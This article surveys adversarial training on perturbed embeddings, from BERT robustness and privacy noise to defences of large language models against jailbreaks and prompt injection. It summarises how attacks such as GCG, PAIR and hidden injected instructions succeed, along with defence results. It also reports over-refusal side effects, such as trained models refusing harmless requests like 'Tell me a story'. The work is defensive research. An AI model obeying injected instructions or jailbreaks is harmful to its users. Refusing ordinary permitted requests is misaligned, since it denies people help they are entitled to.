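Formento and colleagues tested BERT on single sentences from film reviews. Here SemRoDe trained on replacements from TextFooler only:

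| Training | Unaltered | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0 | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| TextFooler examples added | 85.6 | 21.0 | 31.6 | 11.8 | 4.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2 | 26.6 | 32.4 | 16.4 | 3.8 |
| SemRoDe | 85.8 | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 |

SemRoDe was the most accurate under every attack, including three that it had not trained on. It took about 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, including the time to generate the attacks, compared with 13 times for FreeLB++.

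FreeLB++ gave little or no protection in this test, so its success in Li and colleagues' benchmark doesn't carry over reliably. The length of the texts may be part of the reason, since each word matters more in a single sentence than in a full review. The number and size of the steps also matter a lot, so a setting that suits one collection of texts may fail on another.

SemRoDe trains only on vectors that real text can produce, so Formento and colleagues expect it to give no protection against an attacker who can change the embeddings directly.

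### Moving synonyms closer together

A model can also become more robust if its synonyms start out closer together, so that swapping them causes only a small movement. Yang and colleagues do this with an extra loss for each word $w$ in the training text:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{w' \in S} d(w, w') \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\tilde{w} \in N} \min\big(d(w, \tilde{w}), m\big) + m.$$

$S$ contains up to eight synonyms of $w$, $N$ contains randomly chosen words, and $d$ is the distance between two words' vectors. The loss pulls synonyms together and pushes other words away until they are a distance $m$ apart. Unlike the words in RobEn's groups, the synonyms keep separate vectors.

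On full film reviews, this training raised a small convolutional classifier's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 0.6% to 81.1%, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 89.7% to 88.1%. But the attacker chose replacements from the same synonym lists used in training, which helps a defence. When Li and colleagues gave three other defences the attacker's synonyms, accuracy against TextFooler on news rose by 11 to 16 points. Real attackers don't share their lists, and synonym lists don't include typos, although a designer could add some common ones.

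### Noise that hides the text

Someone who sends text to an online service may not want the service to read it, so a program on the user's device can deliberately add noise to the embeddings before sending them. The service's model then has to work with the noisy embeddings. Qu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT*, studied how much accuracy the model loses and how much of it further training can recover.

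Their noise satisfies a condition called $d_\chi$-privacy. Let $M(x)$ be the randomly disturbed version of token $x$. For any two tokens $x$ and $x'$ and any output $y$,

$$\frac{\Pr[M(x) = y]}{\Pr[M(x') = y]} \le e^{\eta\, d(x, x')},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the tokens' embeddings. If two tokens are close together, the output gives little indication of which one the user wrote. A smaller $\eta$ means more noise and more privacy.

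The program picks a random direction and a random length that averages $n/\eta$, where $n$ is the number of values in the vector. BERT's vectors have 768 values, so at $\eta = 100$ the average length is 7.7. The user can send either the noisy vector or the vocabulary token nearest to it. At $\eta = 100$, the second method turned "the emotions are raw and will strike a nerve" into "fine abused are primitive it will slaughter us nerve".

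These movements are far larger than the distances between tokens, which average less than 2. Even so, at $\eta = 175$, where the average movement is 4.4, the original token is still the nearest to the noisy vector 95% of the time. Random movements did little in Miyato and colleagues' experiment for the same reason. A random movement of 4.4 typically takes the vector only about $4.4/\sqrt{768} = 0.16$ towards any particular other token. An adversary could reach the halfway point to a token 1.4 away by moving the vector only 0.7 directly towards it.

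Ordinary BERT did badly on noisy vectors, so Qu and colleagues trained it further on books and Wikipedia with the same noise added. In the most successful version, the model receives noisy text with some tokens hidden and predicts the original hidden tokens. They kept the embedding table fixed because training it made the embeddings harder to disturb, which would have reduced the user's privacy. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent a similar effect.

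The table shows accuracy on film reviews, before and after this adaptation. On text without noise, BERT scored 92.9%.

| $\eta$ | Average movement | Tokens recovered | Noisy vectors, before / after | Nearest tokens, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.4 | 1.5% | 51.3 / 53.6 | 49.2 / 50.9 |
| 75 | 10.2 | 10.8% | 53.1 / 60.9 | 59.1 / 59.1 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 34.0% | 53.0 / 70.4 | 70.3 / 72.3 |
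| 125 | 6.1 | 63.5% | 56.1 / 78.1 | 83.6 / 84.1 |
| 150 | 5.1 | 85.0% | 56.7 / 84.0 | 89.7 / 90.3 |
| 175 | 4.4 | 95.1% | 59.8 / 86.9 | 91.5 / 92.2 |

Adaptation helped a lot with noisy vectors but only a little with nearest tokens, where the replacement step had already removed much of the noise. Even with adaptation, accuracy came within 3 points of the clean score only at noise levels where at least 85% of the tokens were recoverable, so the conflict between accuracy and privacy remained. Qu and colleagues used the same $\eta$ in adaptation and testing, so they didn't test how an adapted model would handle a different amount of noise.

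The recovery figures probably overstate the privacy as well. They come from an attack that looks up the nearest token to each vector and ignores the rest of the sentence. The adapted BERT has learned to predict missing words from noisy text, so a dishonest service might be able to recover more of the original tokens with a similar model. Qu and colleagues left stronger attacks to future work.

The formal guarantee gives little protection at these settings. With $\eta = 100$, one token can be $e^{100}$ times as likely to produce a given output as another token at distance 1, which is no practical limit. The limit is even weaker for longer texts, because the distances add up over all the tokens that differ. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) repeats this concern about length and uses $d_\chi$-privacy as a baseline for a method that avoids sending text.

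*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) tested how easily an attacker could tell inputs apart under several kinds of noise. The measured privacy loss predicted the balance between usefulness and privacy better than the stated privacy parameter did. Methods that perturb one token at a time preserved more useful information but did less to hide private attributes, such as the gender of people who wrote business reviews, even though their relatively small privacy parameters should mean strong privacy.

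*Ask in the Crowd* (2026) builds on $d_\chi$-privacy but adds a shuffler, which mixes messages so that the service can't easily link one to its sender. Shuffling gives a stronger overall guarantee than the noise alone, so a service should be able to reach a given level of privacy with less damage to the text. However, users have to trust whoever runs the shuffler.

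## Training large language models on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training on embeddings returned in 2024 as a way to make large language models harder to misuse. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful reply anyway. One defence is to search for jailbreaks during training and teach the model to refuse them. This is slow because the program has to try many texts and repeat the search as the model changes. Perturbing the embeddings instead is faster because it takes only a few gradient steps.

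Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, compared the computation required by their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), and by R2D2, an earlier method that searches for adversarial text. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the network to make one adversarial example, while CAT needs 10 of each. One update of a 7-billion-parameter model took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

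However, a jailbreak changes words, and the BERT experiments showed that words usually lie far outside the region such training covers. It was therefore unclear whether the less compute-intensive method would stop text-based attacks.

### Towards a refusal, away from a harmful reply

Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ and a safe reply $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The program moves the embeddings of the request so that the harmful reply becomes more likely:

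$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log f(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta_t)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the probability the model gives to a reply. Because of the sign function, each step moves every number in the vectors up or down by the same amount, $\alpha$. CAT takes ten steps and keeps each token's vector within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its original position. Because this limit applies to each token, CAT allows more total movement in a longer request, whereas FreeLB had one limit for the whole text.

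The model then trains on the moved request and on an ordinary request $x_u$ with a good answer $y_u$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \log f(y_u \mid x_u).$$

The first term rewards the refusal, the second penalises the harmful reply, and the third keeps the model useful. The second term can keep falling without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely. Models trained too heavily on it stopped answering harmless requests, so its effect is largely removed once it falls below a set value. Training used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. A variant called CAPO uses no ordinary requests and instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities.

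### A full recipe for GPT-2

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used a similar method to study whether robust models are easier to take apart and understand. The model was GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and it trained on a billion tokens of ordinary web text. Each update works as follows:

1. Look up the token embeddings and compute their average length. The radius $\varepsilon$ is a fixed share of this length. If the average is 4 and the share is 0.10, each vector may move by 0.4.
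2. Start from a small random movement of every token's vector, except that of the special token.
3. Take ten steps of projected gradient ascent, as in FreeLB, to raise the error in predicting the next token, but keep each vector in its own ball.
4. Compute the loss on the original embeddings and on the moved ones, and update all of the model's weights to reduce the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

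Elimadi tried three radii and two weights. The table shows how much the ten-step attack raised each model's loss on new text, and how each model scored on two tests of ordinary ability. In the first, the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to. In the second, it must complete a range of years with a later year, and scores run from −1 to 1.

| Radius | Weight $w$ | Rise in loss under attack | Choosing the person | Completing the years |
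|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack in training | 0 | 1.642 | 99.6% | 0.671 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.494 | 99.5% | 0.559 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.495 | 99.5% | 0.554 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 99.4% | 0.442 |

The attack multiplied the first model's perplexity by about 5.2 and the last model's by 1.4. The first ability did not decline, but the second declined steadily as robustness grew, so a single test of ordinary ability can miss the decline. Elimadi also rejected two of the six adversarially trained models because the ten-step attack harmed them noticeably more than a one-step attack did. These robustness tests all perturbed embeddings, so they don't show whether GPT-2 would also resist changes to the text.

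### Does the protection carry over to text?

Xhonneux and colleagues tested this with 40 harmful requests and several automatic text attacks. GCG uses gradients to choose text, while AutoDAN and PAIR produce more varied prompts. Each cell in the table gives the results before and after CAT. The attack columns show the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful reply, and the last column shows the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

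| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 / 5 | 12.5 / 5 | 27.5 / 15 | 100 / 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 / 5 | 12.5 / 2.5 | 40 / 40 | 97.5 / 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 / 17.5 | 65 / 0 | 90 / 77.5 | 100 / 100 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 / 5 | 60 / 0 | 87.5 / 10 | 100 / 99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 / 5 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 97.5 / 95 |

GCG became much less successful against all five models, but PAIR worked as well as before on Phi-3-mini and almost as well on Mistral. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with CAPO's loss but without moving the embeddings, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request. Moving the embeddings must therefore provide most of the protection.

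They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to moved embeddings and its resistance to GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. When they let an attacker move the embeddings without limit, every model failed.

Part of the protection came from the models refusing too readily. The model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", probably because most harmful requests in its training set were commands. It answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, which were also phrased as commands. Zephyr trained with CAT answered far more of these, but in chat mode it refused 217 of 5,700 general knowledge questions, none of which the original model had refused.

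### Requests outside the training set

CAT protects the region around each request in its training set, but a differently worded request may lie outside all of these regions. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) looks for such requests with a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts that might have led to a given reply. Its method, DAT, generates 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 most effective, and applies CAT to those. Like FreeLB++, DAT sets no maximum radius and limits the perturbation only by the number of steps.

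The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, in per cent, for 100 harmful behaviours. "Random changes" is an attack that tries many randomly altered versions of a request, and "any attack" is the percentage of behaviours for which at least one attack succeeded. The last column is the model's compliance rate on XSTest, a test for exaggerated refusals. MixAT, a method from 2025, trains on both jailbreak texts and perturbed embeddings.

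| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

CAT stopped most of the attacks but hardly affected the diffusion prompts. Training on diffusion prompts alone stopped those prompts but had little effect on the other attacks, and only the combination lowered the overall attack success rate much. Results on Qwen2.5-14B were similar, with overall attack success of 93% for CAT, 75% for MixAT and 18% for DAT. DAT had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator used to attack it.

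Both the number and the quality of the training prompts mattered. Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from one to 16 lowered the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. The model resisted 78% of attacks when Hu and colleagues trained it on the 16 most effective prompts, but 39% when they used the 16 least effective.

All the adversarially trained versions answered fewer harmless requests, although their general knowledge scores barely changed. CAT lowered Llama's answer rate on XSTest's harmless requests by almost 20 points but its general knowledge score by only 0.1.

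### More weight for the hardest examples

CAT gives every harmful example the same weight, including those that the model already handles well. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced WARDEN, which gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Apart from a term that limits how unequal the weights can become, it replaces the average of the losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$ with

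$$T \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/T}\right).$$

Suppose three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3. The fourth example gets 71% of the weight when $T = 1$ and 29% when $T = 10$, which is close to the 25% it would get in an ordinary average. The more effective version of WARDEN recalculates $T$ at every step.

Zhang and colleagues used 40 harmful requests and averaged the success rates of four kinds of attack, including the plain requests. On Mistral 7B, the original model's average was 85%. Adding WARDEN to CAT lowered the average from 10.0% to 5.8%, and adding it to CAPO lowered it from 44.1% to 20.6%. Scores on harmless requests and general knowledge changed little. On Zephyr, adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

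In these tests, the average attack success against MixAT was only 1.3% on Zephyr and 3.1% on Llama 3 8B. Yet Hu and colleagues broke a MixAT version of Llama 3 8B on 77% of behaviours. They used a different set of requests and counted any success instead of averaging, but most of the difference comes from one attack that Zhang and colleagues did not try.

### A proof for a simpler model

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain why training on perturbed embeddings protects a model against changed text. They studied a simplified transformer on a task that can be analysed mathematically. The prompt contains $N$ solved examples, each with a list of numbers $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$ that depends linearly on $x_i$. The model must use these examples to work out the answer for a new list.

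An embedding matrix turns each $x_i$ into a vector. In training, the adversary moves these vectors by up to $\varepsilon$. In testing, the attacker changes the last $M$ lists themselves by up to $\rho$. Fu and Wang prove that the average squared error under attack, $R$, satisfies

$$R \le O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ describe how strongly the embedding matrix stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest of them. $O$ hides constant factors. A larger training radius $\varepsilon$ makes the first term smaller. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves this term, and raising it from 0 to 2 divides the term by 17.

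Fu and Wang conclude that this clearly explains why CAT works on language models, but several steps are missing. The attacker in the proof changes numbers gradually and cannot add or remove anything, whereas a jailbreak may add whole words. The bound falls with $\varepsilon$ only if the singular values stay the same, and training can change them. The proof also allows for an unhelpful kind of robustness. For a fixed embedding matrix, the formula gives an answer for the trained model that shrinks towards zero as $\varepsilon$ grows, and a model that always answers zero is robust only in the way that a model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks.

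The bound is smallest when no singular value is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for unequal singular values and called the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests, trying each attack prompt five times. The table gives results for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to an older OpenAI model's answers on ordinary requests.

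| Model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Answers preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
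| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

CAT lowered attack success in 35 of the 36 tested combinations of model and attack, which is good evidence that the protection carries over to text. It also made the answers much worse, most of all on Mistral. Multiple-choice tests had shown far smaller losses, perhaps because choosing an option is much easier than writing a full answer.

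The penalty's effect is harder to determine. ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral more useful than CAT did, but the other four models less useful. Fu and Wang gave the loss on harmful requests a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust.

These experiments also don't test the theory's main prediction, because they all used a radius of 0.05. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius in CAPO. In their main text, they link larger radii to more robustness and less usefulness, as one would expect, but in their appendix they describe the opposite trend.

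### Vectors against fixed text

Chen, Peng and colleagues reported in *SecPO* (October 2026) that training on embeddings did not help them defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while working for a user. The model should ignore these instructions and carry on with the user's task.

Their comparison used Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest defence trained it on a fixed set of texts with injected instructions. For the embedding versions, they inserted ten extra vectors into each injection and adjusted these for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to obey. They tried three positions for the vectors:

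| Training | Steps | Attack success | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Vectors in random gaps | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Vectors in random gaps | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
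| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

None of the six versions beat fixed text. Taking more steps lowered attack success in every position, but also lowered the other scores.

This contradicts the jailbreak results less directly than it may seem to, because the perturbations differed and so did what the models had to learn. CAT moves each of the request's own vectors within a small ball, while Chen and colleagues added new vectors to an existing text. A model can counter a jailbreak with a short standard refusal, but under prompt injection it must keep doing useful work and decide which instructions to follow.

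The tests differed too. The 1.8% was measured on fixed attack templates similar to ones the fixed-text defence had trained on. When attackers could adapt their text to this model, they succeeded on 84.6% to 95.1% of examples. Chen and colleagues give no such figures for the six embedding versions, so it is unknown whether those would have better resisted adaptive attacks, which matter most.

They searched for text instead. During training, another language model proposed and revised injections, making up to 240 attempts per example. Running many queries at once made the search practical, and training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. The search and a new loss together lowered the success rate of the adaptive attacks to between 7.0% and 12.3%, with little change in usefulness. With the older loss, the range was 23.5% to 31.9%.

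The new loss, also called SecPO, compares the model's behaviour with the original model's behaviour on clean text. The older loss used the original model's behaviour on injected text, where that model obeys the attacker.

Text is also easier to reuse across models than perturbed embeddings, which have meaning only inside the model that produced them. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on the injections they had found for Llama, without searching for new ones, and adaptive attacks then succeeded on 1.8% to 13.3% of examples.

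### Typos and ordinary tasks

None of the main tests in these papers covers ordinary questions with typos or words the model has never seen. The closest test is the attack with random changes. CAT reduced its success rate from 99% to 0% on Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 11% on Qwen2.5-14B. Training on diffusion prompts alone left the success rate at 88% on Llama, so perturbing the embeddings helped against altered text.

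But a model can pass that test by refusing anything that looks strange. Someone who misspells a question about medicine or mathematics needs the model to recover the meaning and answer correctly. CAT rewards the same refusal for every harmful request, however the embeddings are perturbed, so it gives the model little practice in recovering meaning. Like FreeLB, it can't represent typos that change the number of tokens.

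Training on correct answers to ordinary tasks, as FreeLB did, seems more likely to help. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used perturbed embeddings this way to train Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks in sequence, including sorting news and writing headlines. The average score rose from 55.2 to 55.9, or from 55.6 to 57.9 when training also included examples from earlier tasks. These gains were on ordinary text, much like those Miyato and colleagues sought in 2016.

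A direct test would be easy because Hu and colleagues have released their models. Anyone could give these and the original models the same ordinary questions, with and without typos, and compare how many each gets wrong or refuses to answer.
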